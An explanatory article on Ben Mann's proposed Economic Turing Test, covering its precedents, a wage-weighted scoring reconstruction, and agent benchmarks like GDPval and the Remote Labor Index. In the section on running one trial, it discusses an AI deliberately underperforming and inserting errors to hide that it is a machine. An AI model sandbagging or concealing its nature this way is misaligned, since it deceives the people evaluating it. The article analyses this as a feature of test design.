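# Ben Mann's Economic Turing Test for transformative AI and his forecast of 2028

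## What Mann said and where the idea came from

The Economic Turing Test is a proposed way to tell when artificial intelligence is capable enough to reshape the economy. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step work with tools and limited supervision, does a real job for a trial period. It passes the test for that job if the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is a machine. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described the idea in two podcast interviews in mid-2025. He proposed that "transformative AI" will have arrived once agents can pass for about half of all jobs, weighted by money. He also gave even odds of some kind of superintelligence by about 2028.

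Mann worked at OpenAI on GPT-3, a large language model released in 2020, and left at the end of that year with a group of colleagues to start Anthropic. By 2025 he was its tech lead for product engineering. In Alan D. Thompson's transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he says he no longer does AI research himself. Anthropic sells the kind of agent that would take the test, so Mann sees up close what such agents can do and has a commercial interest in employers wanting them.

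### From Turing's game to transformative AI

The name comes from the computer scientist Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging machine intelligence by an imitation game. A human examiner converses by text with two unseen parties, a person and a computer posing as a person, and the computer passes if the examiner cannot tell which one it is. People often use Turing's name for a much looser test, a one-to-one chat in which nobody has told the human that the other party might be a program. In his 2023 essay *Beyond the Turing Test*, the software engineer Steve Newman points out that passing this looser version proves little, because ELIZA, a 1960s program with a small stock of canned phrases, reportedly convinced some of its users that it was human.

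Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do, but definitions differ. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has collected several. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), by Google DeepMind researchers, reviews nine prominent definitions, starting with Turing's test, and instead proposes levels from "Emerging" to "Superhuman". Others have defined AGI by a sum of money, such as $100 billion in profit.

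The meaning of AGI has also changed. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that the term once covered physical skills. When robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, researchers narrowed it to cognitive tasks, and later to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Two people can therefore agree on what a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

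Mann called AGI "a loaded term" and said he rarely used it inside Anthropic any more. He preferred "transformative AI", which he defined by whether the technology is "causing transformation in society and the economy". By this definition, a system could be very bad at many things people do and still count if it changed the economy enough.

Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people across most fields. Mann gave no exact threshold for it. When Lenny Rachitsky, host of Lenny's Podcast, asked how one would recognise it, Mann returned to the Economic Turing Test and spoke of agents passing for "some sufficient number of jobs". That blurs superintelligence with transformative AI, because an agent that employers would hire for half of all jobs has shown that it is about as good as the people they would otherwise have hired, but it need not be far better.

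### The two interviews

Mann first gave his definition to Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, the hosts of the technology podcast No Priors, in the episode *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). Five weeks later he gave it to Rachitsky in different words.

| | No Priors, 12 June 2025 | Lenny's Podcast, 20 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the hiring trial | about a month | one to three months |
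| What the basket holds | "economically valuable tasks" | "money-weighted jobs" |
| Share that agents must pass | 50% | about 50% |

The change in the middle row matters most. A job consists of many tasks, so an agent could do half the tasks in the economy and still be unable to fill many jobs on its own, if the other half were scattered through nearly every occupation. The July wording also suits the hiring trial better, since an employer who hires someone is usually filling a job. Mann did not remark on the difference and may not have intended one. These were spoken answers, and in July he said that "the exact thresholds don't really matter that much".

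Mann wanted the number to serve as a marker of transformative AI. He compared the set of jobs to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation, and said that if agents passed for half of the basket of jobs, he would expect massive effects on world GDP and employment. He expected these effects to take time because institutions are "sticky", in his word, and change slowly even after a technology makes the change possible.

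Mann defines transformative AI by its effect on the economy, but an agent can pass every hiring trial in the basket before the economy has changed at all. Passing the test is better understood as an early sign of transformation. Mann seems to have meant it that way, since he told Rachitsky that once these things are possible, "you know that it's the start of a new ..."

As evidence from his own company, Mann said on the No Priors podcast that Anthropic's models had done very well in the interviews it gives to human job applicants. He did not claim that they had passed the Economic Turing Test. Nobody had begun a rigorous hiring trial, and Mann thought interviews were a poor predictor of job performance.

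Interviews may be even less informative about machines than about people. Newman had called the standard interview "hopeless" for AI two years earlier, for a reason he took from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person does one thing well, we can usually guess what related things they can do, but the same guess fails for an AI program because its competence may be extremely narrow. Interviews also leave little time to explain a complicated situation, so their questions need little context, and language models handled that kind of question best. Anthropic's anecdote is therefore weak evidence about employability, though it explains why someone in Mann's position would want a trial that lasts for weeks.

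### Older tests built on jobs

"I didn't come up with this, but I really like it," Mann told Rachitsky. He did not say who came up with it. The idea is at least twenty years older than the interviews.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founding researchers of AI, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces the main passage. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and researchers could measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines perform acceptably. Nilsson's examples, taken from the classifications of America's Job Bank, include financial examiner, paralegal, computer programmer, dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counselor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and he answered by asking what they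 thought human-level AI meant, given that humans do every one of them.

Nilsson's test already contains much of Mann's version. It measures the fraction of jobs that programs can do with ordinary competence. Like Mann, Nilsson also moved from measuring effect to measuring capability. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) reports that he first required programs to perform the jobs, then required only that they be able to automate them, whether or not anyone did so. Part of his reason was that many present-day jobs would disappear anyway, as buggy whip making had.

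Mann's test differs from Nilsson's in its scoring and its judge. Nilsson's fraction counts every kind of job equally, so a dishwasher weighs the same as a financial examiner, whereas Mann weights jobs by money. Mann also leaves the decision about what counts as acceptable work to an employer who has watched the work for a month or more, while Nilsson did not say who decides. The employer learns only afterwards that the worker was a machine, and this concealment makes Mann's test a descendant of Turing's. Nilsson did not require concealment, and it would be hard to apply to half of the jobs on his list, since anyone hiring a roofer's helper would notice that it was a robot.

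Nilsson and Mann were also asking different questions. Nilsson's lecture slides put the employment test next to Turing's, under the heading of whether computational systems can be intelligent and how we would know. Mann set that question aside and asked when to expect the economy to change.

The 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small AI safety organisation, may link Mann to Nilsson. It ranks four possible definitions of AGI by apparent difficulty. The easiest is a version of the Turing test in which a program must fool half the judges over thirty minutes of conversation. Next come a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, a robot that earns a university degree, and finally Nilsson's employment test, which the post favours. Mann told Rachitsky that he had once worked at MIRI for a couple of months. He never named Nilsson, so this shows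 only that the idea was circulating among people he knew.

MIRI suggested running Nilsson's test as a set of vocational exams, one for each job on an agreed list, like the written and driving exams for a commercial truck licence. Exams are cheaper and easier to repeat than a month of employment, but MIRI gave a reason to distrust them in the same post. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, and as late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good took grandmaster chess as a sign that machine "ultra-intelligence" was close. Computers later beat the best players, but general intelligence did not follow. A machine could likewise pass any fixed exam by a narrow method, which would be harder to do in a real job because the demands keep changing.

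Newman's proposal is the closest of the earlier ones to Mann's hiring trial. He argued that the useful question about an AI was whether it could hold down a job, and he proposed testing this with trial projects, substantial pieces of work that would take a skilled person hours or days. He also considered counting the workers AI has displaced, but judged that measure inadequate because the data are often missing, regulation and habit keep people in jobs a machine could do, and the count comes in long after machines have become able to do the work.

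Newman also addressed the old question of which humans a "human-level" AI should be compared with. In art, for example, the standard could be the average person, who can barely draw, or Leonardo. Newman chose the people who now do the work for a living, and an employer in Mann's trial would make much the same comparison. But Newman admitted that he could not see how to design a self-contained project for jobs that involve a lot of dealings with colleagues and customers. Mann's version avoids that difficulty by putting the agent into the job itself, though this makes the test much slower and more expensive.

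Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, also proposed a test that uses money as the measure. Suleyman (2023), in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Fortune (2023) had reported the plan a month earlier from his forthcoming book. The AI would have to think up an original product, write the business plan, find manufacturers and put the item on sale. People would still approve some steps, open the bank account and sign the contracts. In July 2023 Suleyman thought that something like this could be as little as two years away, which would have been July 2025, the month of Mann's second interview.

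Like Mann, Suleyman said he was not asking whether a machine is intelligent "as such", and he too wanted to get away from AGI. He called what would pass his test "artificial capable intelligence", a stage between the AI of 2023 and AGI. His test is a single feat in one line of business, and it is very hard, since few competent employees could turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months. Mann's test sets a lower bar for each job but covers a much wider range of work. An AI could fail Suleyman's test and still be a good bookkeeper, or pass it with one lucky product without showing any ability in nursing or law.

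A later test of this kind is the "Turing-AGI Test", which DeepLearning.AI, an online education company, proposed in *how to test for artificial general intelligence*. A computer trains for a job such as call-centre operator, then does the work with continuing feedback, and passes if it performs as well as a skilled human. DeepLearning.AI shares Mann's complaint that AGI has become a term of hype, but it wants to keep the term and give it a test, whereas Mann stopped using it.

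### Who coined the phrase, and how the press told it

None of these predecessors used the phrase "economic Turing test". Nilsson wrote about employment, Suleyman about a "modern" Turing test, and Newman about holding down a job. It is therefore still unclear who coined the phrase, though Mann's disclaimer is the best evidence that someone else did.

Despite the disclaimer, the financial news site Benzinga credited Mann with the phrase. The show notes for his second interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*, call it "Ben's" test. They present it as a way of knowing when we have achieved AGI, although he had just explained that he avoids that term.

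The definition received little coverage. Ground News' *Anthropic Co-founder Proposes Economic Turing Test To Determine AI Progress*, a page that collects different outlets' reports of the same story, lists two articles, one from Benzinga and one from the technology site OfficeChai. The one-line summary of the Benzinga piece describes a test of whether AI can "perform economically valuable tasks". This is close to Mann's June wording but omits the employer, the trial period and the surprise at the end. Without those details, the test differs little from OpenAI's definition of AGI.

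## How the test works, from one job to half the economy

Mann described the whole hiring trial, from the contract to the disclosure, in one sentence in *Anthropic’s Benjamin Mann*, so anyone who wanted to run a trial would have to work out many of the details themselves. A pass counts only for the role tested, such as paralegal.

### Running one trial

Mann did not explain how to hide the machine from the employer through three months of video calls and payroll forms. To settle the matter of consent, an employer could agree beforehand to take on several contractors, some of them machines, without learning which, much as patients in a drug trial accept that they may get a placebo. But the employer would then be looking for machines, which is different from judging how well a paralegal does the job.

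In *Capability Inversion* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans studies how best to design a test that separates people from AI systems, and finds that a capable AI can still fail it. An AI can deliberately perform below its ability to look human, but it cannot perform above it. It can give itself away by performing "suspiciously well" when it overestimates what people can do, as well as by doing badly. An AI that badly overestimates people in even one domain cannot reliably pass an optimally designed test. Gans expects some of these misjudgements to persist as AI improves, partly because examples of successful work teach little about how people fail.

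Suppose the paralegal summarises 400 pages in two minutes without a mistake. That would please an employer, but it would also reveal to an examiner that the paralegal is a machine. To avoid detection, the agent would have to slow down and make a few deliberate errors. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that put Turing's test into practice, simulated typing errors may have done more than intelligence to fool the judges, according to *how to test for artificial general intelligence*.

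Gans's result implies that a strictly blind trial could reject a worker for being too good. It does not imply that agents would fail Mann's test, because an ordinary employer is not running Gans's optimal test and may never think to check whether a worker is a machine. Mann wanted to learn about the economy, and for that purpose, hiding the agent's identity is useful only to guard against prejudice.

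Secrecy also means that the employer pays the agent a person's rate, so the decision depends on the quality of its work. An employer who knew it was an agent, available for a few hundred dollars a month, might keep it even if its work were mediocre. Conversely, an agent that does superb work but costs more in computing than a human salary would pass a blind trial and never find a buyer. Mann did not mention cost, but a marker of economic change has to include it. A simple rule would be that the agent's full cost, including supervision, must not exceed the going wage for the role.

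He also did not say which human the agent competes with. A firm with many good applicants will turn away an agent that a firm with none would keep, so the same agent could pass in one town and fail in another.

The result also depends on how much help the agent gets. In the July interview Mann advised users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to start over when an attempt fails, and to ask three more times if necessary, because a fresh start succeeds much more often than continued correction. This is sensible advice for a user, but a manager who must read four drafts from an employee and throw away three is doing part of the employee's job. A fair trial would count those hours against the agent.

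A single success would be only anecdotal evidence. Even ten trials cannot reliably distinguish an agent that most employers want from one that exactly half would keep, because the second agent still has about a one-in-six chance of passing seven or more. A better pass mark than 100% would be the rate at which employers keep people after probation in the same role, since they let some of them go too.

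The length of the trial matters most for catching rare, serious mistakes. An agent that makes a ruinous error once in 200 working days on average has a 90% chance of getting through a one-month trial (21 working days) without one, and a 73% chance of getting through three months. An undetected failing could do more damage in an agent than in a human hire, because an employer who is pleased with the trial may install hundreds of copies of the agent, which are likely to share the failing.

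### Adding up the jobs

Mann gave no formula for the second stage, in which the results for single roles become a verdict on the economy. The following is a reconstruction, and it reads "money-weighted" as weighted by wages:

S = Σ wᵢ pᵢ

Here wᵢ is job i's share of all wages, and pᵢ is 1 if agents pass the hiring trial for that job and 0 otherwise. Transformative AI has arrived when S is at least 0.5.

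An invented economy of 100 workers shows how the weighting behaves.

| Job | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 10 | $150,000 | $1.50 million | 22% |
| Engineers | 20 | $120,000 | $2.40 million | 35% |
| Clerks | 30 | $45,000 | $1.35 million | 20% |
| Manual workers | 40 | $40,000 | $1.60 million | 23% |

If agents pass for managers and engineers, they cover only 30% of the workers but 57% of the wages, so S clears the threshold. If they pass for clerks and manual workers instead, they cover 70% of the workers but only 43% of the wages, so S falls short. Engineers matter most because, without them, agents would have to pass for all three other jobs to reach half the wages.

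Weighting jobs by money suits a test meant to warn of a jump in GDP, because wages are a rough guide to how much a job contributes to output. It suits a test about employment much less well, because an economy in which machines could replace 70 workers out of 100 faces an upheaval whether or not it passes the test. Mann expected both kinds of effect from the same threshold. Counting the replaceable workers as well as calculating S would show when the two diverge.

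Scoring each job as 1 or 0 is also crude, because "engineer" covers many positions and agents will be employable in some of them long before others. If pᵢ were instead the fraction of positions in which agents pass, S would rise gradually, and there would be no need to argue about where one job ends and the next begins.

In either form, pᵢ measures what agents could do if employers wanted them, which can be far more than they are doing. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, treats the two separately. In the middle of its three scenarios for 2030, AI affects 30% of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, but people use it only 40% of the times those tasks come up, so AI is used in 12% of the work.

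### Tasks and jobs

In the invented economy, Mann's June wording, which uses a basket of tasks, and his July wording could give results as far apart as 50% and zero. This would happen if agents could do half the tasks in each of the four jobs, measured by pay, but couldn't do any whole job on their own.

Real jobs tend to mix tasks that are easy for machines with tasks that are hard for them. In *The Turing Trap*, Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) gives the example of a radiologist. AI may read mammograms better than a person, but the official US list of the occupation's duties has twenty-six other entries, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing a care plan with other doctors. Brynjolfsson and two colleagues had earlier examined 950 occupations and found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most of them but all of the tasks in none. That study dates from 2018, before language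 models could act as agents, so the finding of none is out of date. It still shows how large the gap can be between the number of jobs AI can do in part and the number it can do in full.

Mann himself gave the example of an automated system from Intercom, a customer-service software company that works with Anthropic, which he said resolved 82% of enquiries without human involvement. This does not mean that agents would pass a hiring trial for 82% of customer-service jobs, or for any. Mann said the staff moved on to harder cases, including some they would previously have dropped for lack of time, so an agent applying for one of those jobs would now face the harder cases from the start.

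The job count is therefore the stricter of the two, though employers may relax it a little. Employers hire people who can't do everything in the job description, and they might keep an agent that does nine-tenths of the work very well if a colleague can easily do the rest.

### Why the weights need a date

Mann's definition has drawn hardly any direct response beyond news items and show notes. The relevant arguments come from people discussing other definitions of AGI, or automation in general, and several concern how jobs should be weighted.

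The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, objects to any definition based on "economically valuable work". He argues that once machines outperform people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable and people find something else to do, so the definition's target moves as machines approach it. A thousand years ago, nobody could have imagined that so few people would farm and so many would be management consultants or rheumatologists.

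The formula shows how this could happen. If agents passed the test for managers and engineers in the invented economy, employers could hire agents instead, and the pay of both groups might fall by a quarter. Their share of wages would then drop from 57% to just under 50%. That would put S back below the threshold, even though the agents were as capable as before.

A less arbitrary pay cut comes from Korinek and colleagues. In their extreme scenario, whose likelihood they do not estimate, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower in 2030 than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations are 34% higher. If clerks count as cognitive workers, these changes reduce S in the invented economy from 57% to 51% before anyone changes jobs. Many people do change jobs in the scenario, which would lower S further.

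The remedy is to fix the weights at a date before automation changes them. Korinek and colleagues do this in their model by weighting each task by its share of labour payments in 2024, which they treat as the last year before the use of large language models spread.

ParrotRobot (2025), a pseudonymous engineer on the forum LessWrong, objects to fixed weights in *ParrotRobot's Shortform* and prefers to measure after the economy has adjusted. More than half of England's workers were once in agriculture, so weights fixed at that time would imply that farm machines now outperform humans at most valuable work, which would be an odd thing to say. A commenter called robo replies with a hypothetical in which someone in 1800 telephones 2025 to ask how much of the economy mechanised farming takes up, hears a tiny number, and concludes that tractors will never matter. ParrotRobot answers that, with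 fixed weights, fifty years of ordinary software could pass the test by gradually automating half of today's tasks, without anyone feeling that AGI had arrived.

For Mann's purpose, robo has the stronger argument, because mechanised farming was the kind of transformation Mann wanted a marker for. ParrotRobot's worry about slow, ordinary software also applies less to a hiring trial than to a count of tasks. Spreadsheets took over many of a bookkeeper's tasks, but nobody could have hired a spreadsheet as a bookkeeper.

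Fixed weights become outdated as jobs change. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, so a basket of jobs from that year would poorly represent today's economy. Statisticians who track inflation have the same problem and update their basket periodically. Mann's forecast covers only a few years, so weights from 2024 should be accurate enough.

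### How much of the wage bill software can reach

A software agent can fill a job only if a person could do the whole job through a computer. The best-known estimate of how many jobs meet this condition comes from *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (Dingel and Neiman, 2020), which was written to find out how much of the economy could carry on during the COVID-19 lockdowns. Dingel and Neiman used US survey data on what each occupation involves to rule out any that required, for example, daily work outdoors or operating vehicles. That left 37% of US jobs. Because those jobs pay better than average, they account for 46% of all wages.

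If agents passed the hiring trial for every one of them, S would be 0.46. On this estimate, software-only agents cannot reach Mann's threshold in the United States, however intelligent they are.

Dingel and Neiman call their figure an upper bound, because they excluded only jobs that clearly could not be done from home and ignored many things that would make working from home difficult. When they classified the occupations by their own judgement, they found that 32% of jobs, accounting for 42% of wages, could be done from home. Their main method counts 98% of teachers as able to work from home, which looked reasonable in April 2020. Without the teachers, the share of jobs drops by about six percentage points.

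Other considerations point the other way. The 46% figure is calculated as if all occupations involved the same hours, so if people in desk jobs work longer than average, their true share of wages is higher. The estimate also predates the spread of remote work that followed the lockdowns. Finally, it is four points below the threshold, and Mann had said that the exact threshold hardly mattered.

Under a broader definition of desk work, 62% of US workers are knowledge workers, according to the model behind Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language guide to the Korinek scenarios. But the model counts all sales staff as knowledge workers, including shop assistants, who may do mostly mental work but still have to be in the shop. Dingel and Neiman found that only 28% of sales jobs could be done from home.

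The result also depends on which place's jobs are in the basket. Jobs that people can do from home account for 66% of wages in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, and 64% in Washington, DC, but only 34% in Cape Coral and Fort Myers, Florida. Poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs. They make up under a quarter of jobs in Mexico and Turkey, compared with more than 40% in Sweden and the United Kingdom. Mann spoke of effects on world GDP but didn't name a country for the basket. A world basket weighted by money would give more weight to rich countries, but hardly enough to raise the total above the American figure.

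The June wording would raise the ceiling because desk tasks within physical jobs would count. In an example from Anthropic's guide, AI may chart a patient's vital signs and order the ward's supplies for a nurse, but it cannot bathe a patient. Counting by tasks would add part of the nurse's pay to the total, while counting by jobs would add none of it until robots improve a great deal. The Korinek model leaves out rapid advances in robotics.

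### Imitation and reorganisation

Brynjolfsson argues in his essay that AI should not aim to imitate humans. When machines copy what workers already do, he says, workers lose bargaining power, and income and influence pass to whoever controls the machines. People remain indispensable, and can insist on a share of the value created, if machines instead let them do things that nobody could do before. He also thinks imitation creates less value. He imagines the legendary inventor Daedalus automating every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to weaving tunics. The Greeks would have had a life of leisure but nowhere near modern health or living standards, because most of the value created since then comes from goods and services they did not have. According to *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023), his objection to the Turing test is that it creates an "automation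 mindset" in AI research.

Much of this also applies to Mann's test, in which an agent scores only by filling an existing job. An AI that discovered a new class of antibiotics but could not hold any job would add nothing to S.

The best reply is that Mann proposed a measure, and people can measure something without wanting more of it. Anyone who shares Brynjolfsson's fear has a particular reason to want to know how much of the wage bill machines could take over. Passing the test also doesn't determine how people will use the agent. Brynjolfsson himself grants that most technologies both replace and augment workers, depending on how people deploy them. An agent that could displace a clerk in a large firm might let a sole trader run a business she couldn't have staffed. The reply is weaker when the people adopting the measure also build the agents, because developers tend to train for whatever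 they measure.

A different objection is that firms may not fill their existing jobs with agents at all. Brynjolfsson asks what would have happened if Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers into ordinary bookshops. Costs would have fallen a little. Amazon instead rebuilt bookselling around a website, with a far larger selection and customer reviews. A hiring trial would not have predicted this, because the website drew customers away from the shops that employed cashiers rather than taking over the cashiers' jobs.

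A defender of Mann could answer that S is then a lower bound. If agents can fill half of all jobs as they stand, firms that redesign work around agents should be able to automate at least as much. A high S would still be informative, but a low S wouldn't be much reassurance that AI's effect will be small. This is a good answer to the Amazon case. It also makes the 46% ceiling less strict, because an employer could split off the computer-based part of a job into a separate one.

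It works less well against *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which doubts that capability translates so directly into change and criticises the habit of judging AI's economic prospects from benchmarks that test one agent in isolation. In the paper's model, people and AI agents sort themselves into competing firms, and market structure does not shift steadily in one direction as the agents improve. Past a certain point, for example, firms shrink because a few agents can supply the whole market. The model helps explain how AI can improve quickly across many fields with relatively little economic transformation.

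Mann's trial is more realistic than a benchmark, but it still tests one agent at a time, working among people. In the invented economy, the agent that passed the trial as a manager was managing human engineers, and the agents that passed as engineers had a human manager to catch their mistakes. The formula adds the two results to get 57%, as if the agents would do equally well working for each other. An employer would have to test a whole team of agents together to find out whether they would.

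## What measurements of AI agents at work show

No hiring trial of the kind Mann described appears to have been published, though a company could have run one privately. A few people have openly put agents into real jobs, and researchers have measured how well agents do separate pieces of professional work. Those measurements give clearer numbers than a job would, but they leave out much of what an employer sees over a month.

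### Agents in real jobs

Anthropic's own experiment came closest to a hiring decision. In 2025 the company put Claude in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. The experiment, Project Vend, lasted a month, according to Al-Sibai at the news site Futurism, the same length as the trial in Mann's June wording. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, quickly found suppliers for unusual requests. But it lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a small fraction of their value, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic concluded that if it were going into the office vending business, "we would not hire Claudius".

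Anthropic thought that a better set-up and better models would fix most of the failures. In a second phase, it gave the agent newer models and customer-management software, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared, though legal problems and manipulation by customers continued. Because Anthropic kept altering the system, the agent that made a profit was not the same one it had earlier declined to hire. The shop also differed from Mann's test in that customers knew they were dealing with an AI, and Anthropic had built the agent it was judging as an employer.

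*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes HurumoAI, the journalist Evan Ratliff's start-up. Agents served as co-chief executive, chief technology officer and heads of sales and human resources, and one of them supervised a human intern. Ratliff wanted to explore what agents can and cannot do, and he documented the results on a podcast. He was not choosing between agents and human applicants for a job.

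Asanify's *We Gave an AI a Real HR Job* is a weaker example, because the company is a software vendor describing its own experiment and has an interest in the result. Asanify also gave its agent written instructions for every workflow, including what to do when a tool fails, and few new employees get that much help.

### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents roughly as a client would test a contractor. It uses 240 past projects, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, including product animations, architectural plans, audio editing and data analysis. The projects had taken people a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9 hours.

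An agent receives the brief and the input files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the agent's work passes this test.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed six projects, or 2.5% of the total. Across all the agents, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the submissions and missing parts in 36%. One failed video ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mann's test weights work by money, so the more relevant figure is the share of the projects' value that Manus earned. This was $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, which is lower than 2.5% because the projects it completed were cheaper than average.

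Scores have risen steeply since then. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations. It scored 21.25%, or 51 projects, one more than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Better equipment explains some of the rise, but most of it seems to come from better models. In the first round agents had an hour per project and a budget of $30. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even with an earlier set of upgrades. The three models in the mid-2026 round had much the same equipment, yet their scores ranged from 6.3% to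 15.8%. One difference was that Fable 5 had three times the budget of the other two, to cover its higher prices.

Evaluators spent 11 minutes on a typical submission in the first round, which is quick compared with a hiring trial. They agreed 94% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when nearly everything fails, and Mazeika and colleagues expected it to fall as the work improved. Some failures are easy to miss. GPT-5.5 was asked for a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom, and it supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had passed 6.25%.

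The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, which excludes customer service. It also leaves out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and back-end programming, which evaluators could not easily inspect in their web viewer. The agent gets one attempt with no feedback, whereas an employee can learn from early mistakes.

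A score of 21% should not be compared with 100% either, because the hiring trial only requires an agent to be about as good as a typical hire. A second freelancer given the same brief would sometimes produce something worse than the chosen professional's work.

The projects will also become less typical of freelance work as that work changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects have larger budgets.

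### Office tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* is closer to Mann's market basket because its designers chose jobs by their economic value. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five predominantly digital occupations with the highest total wages. The 44 resulting occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

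GDPval counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its tasks were, after weighting them by factors such as importance and frequency. An agent could therefore win every GDPval task in an occupation and still be unable to do up to two-fifths of the job. The score also omits Mann's weighting by money, because each occupation supplies five of the 220 tasks used for the published results, whatever its wage bill.

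Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the full set of 1,320 tasks on their own work. A task takes an expert seven hours on average. Typical tasks are preparing a price quotation for medical equipment and writing a report on an insurance claim. Other experts in the same occupation compare an AI's answer with a professional's without being told which is which, and they spend over an hour on each comparison. The comparisons were not fully blind, because Grok's answers sometimes included its name.

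In the first results, experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026 the best score was 74%. In April OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9%.

The 84.9% figure means that experts usually liked GPT-5.5's work at least as much as an experienced professional's, not that the model could do 85% of the work in these occupations. For comparison, two equally good professionals would each beat the other about half the time, leaving ties aside. If an employer judged applicants only on self-contained assignments like these, GPT-5.5 would be a strong candidate.

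An employer in a hiring trial would judge much more than GDPval measures. Its tasks come with all the necessary context and allow one submission. They exclude communication with other people, proprietary software and work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, performance got worse.

Other benchmarks test some of the missing abilities. Mercor's APEX-Agents covers banking, consulting and legal tasks, and mixes the relevant documents with unrelated files. Its best score in February 2026 was 30%, though its designers deliberately made the tasks hard for AI. HiL-Bench tests whether an agent notices missing information and asks about it. The best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard for HiL-Bench is about 80%.

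OpenAI has since changed how it reports progress. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) gives results from GDPval-AA, an outside version of the test. In that version, as Brand and Burnham described it in February, an AI judge compares the models' answers with one another, not with human work. GPT-5.6 Sol led GPT-5.5 by 254 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about four comparisons in five. Models are still improving quickly at these tasks, but the new ratings cannot show how they compare with professionals. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, contain no GDPval score.

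### Why the two scores differ

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | three evaluators taking a client's view | experts in the same occupation |
| Human work used for comparison | the freelancer's finished project | an experienced professional's answer |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best score, February 2026 | about 4% | 74% |
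| Latest score | 21.25% (autumn 2026) | 84.9% (April 2026) |

The gap between the two benchmarks' scores has lasted well beyond 2025. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, so a difference between models cannot explain the gap.

The length of the projects doesn't account for most of the gap. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long they had taken a person, agents succeeded about as often on the long ones as on the short ones. Agents could not do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, while current models finished some coding work in minutes that takes a person hours. Length could still matter within a single trade, because long projects may happen to involve easier kinds of work.

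Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* emphasizes instructions more, contrasting GDPval's detailed tasks with the vaguer briefs that freelancers get. This argument is less persuasive, because the freelancers who supplied the projects also supplied the briefs and files needed to complete them. Brand and Burnham say both benchmarks give the agent exactly the information it needs.

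The kind of product seems to matter most. GDPval answers are mostly text, spreadsheets and slides, while the freelance projects often require video, 3D models or technical drawings, which agents struggle to produce and check. The freelance projects that agents completed in 2025 fit this explanation, since they included written reports, code for interactive charts, and some simple audio and image work.

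If so, an agent might pass a trial as an analyst long before it could pass one as an animator, and neither benchmark's score can be used to estimate the share of jobs in the whole basket that agents could pass. Brand and Burnham argue that, because the tasks are so self-contained, even near-perfect scores on both would indicate capable assistants rather than replacements for whole jobs.

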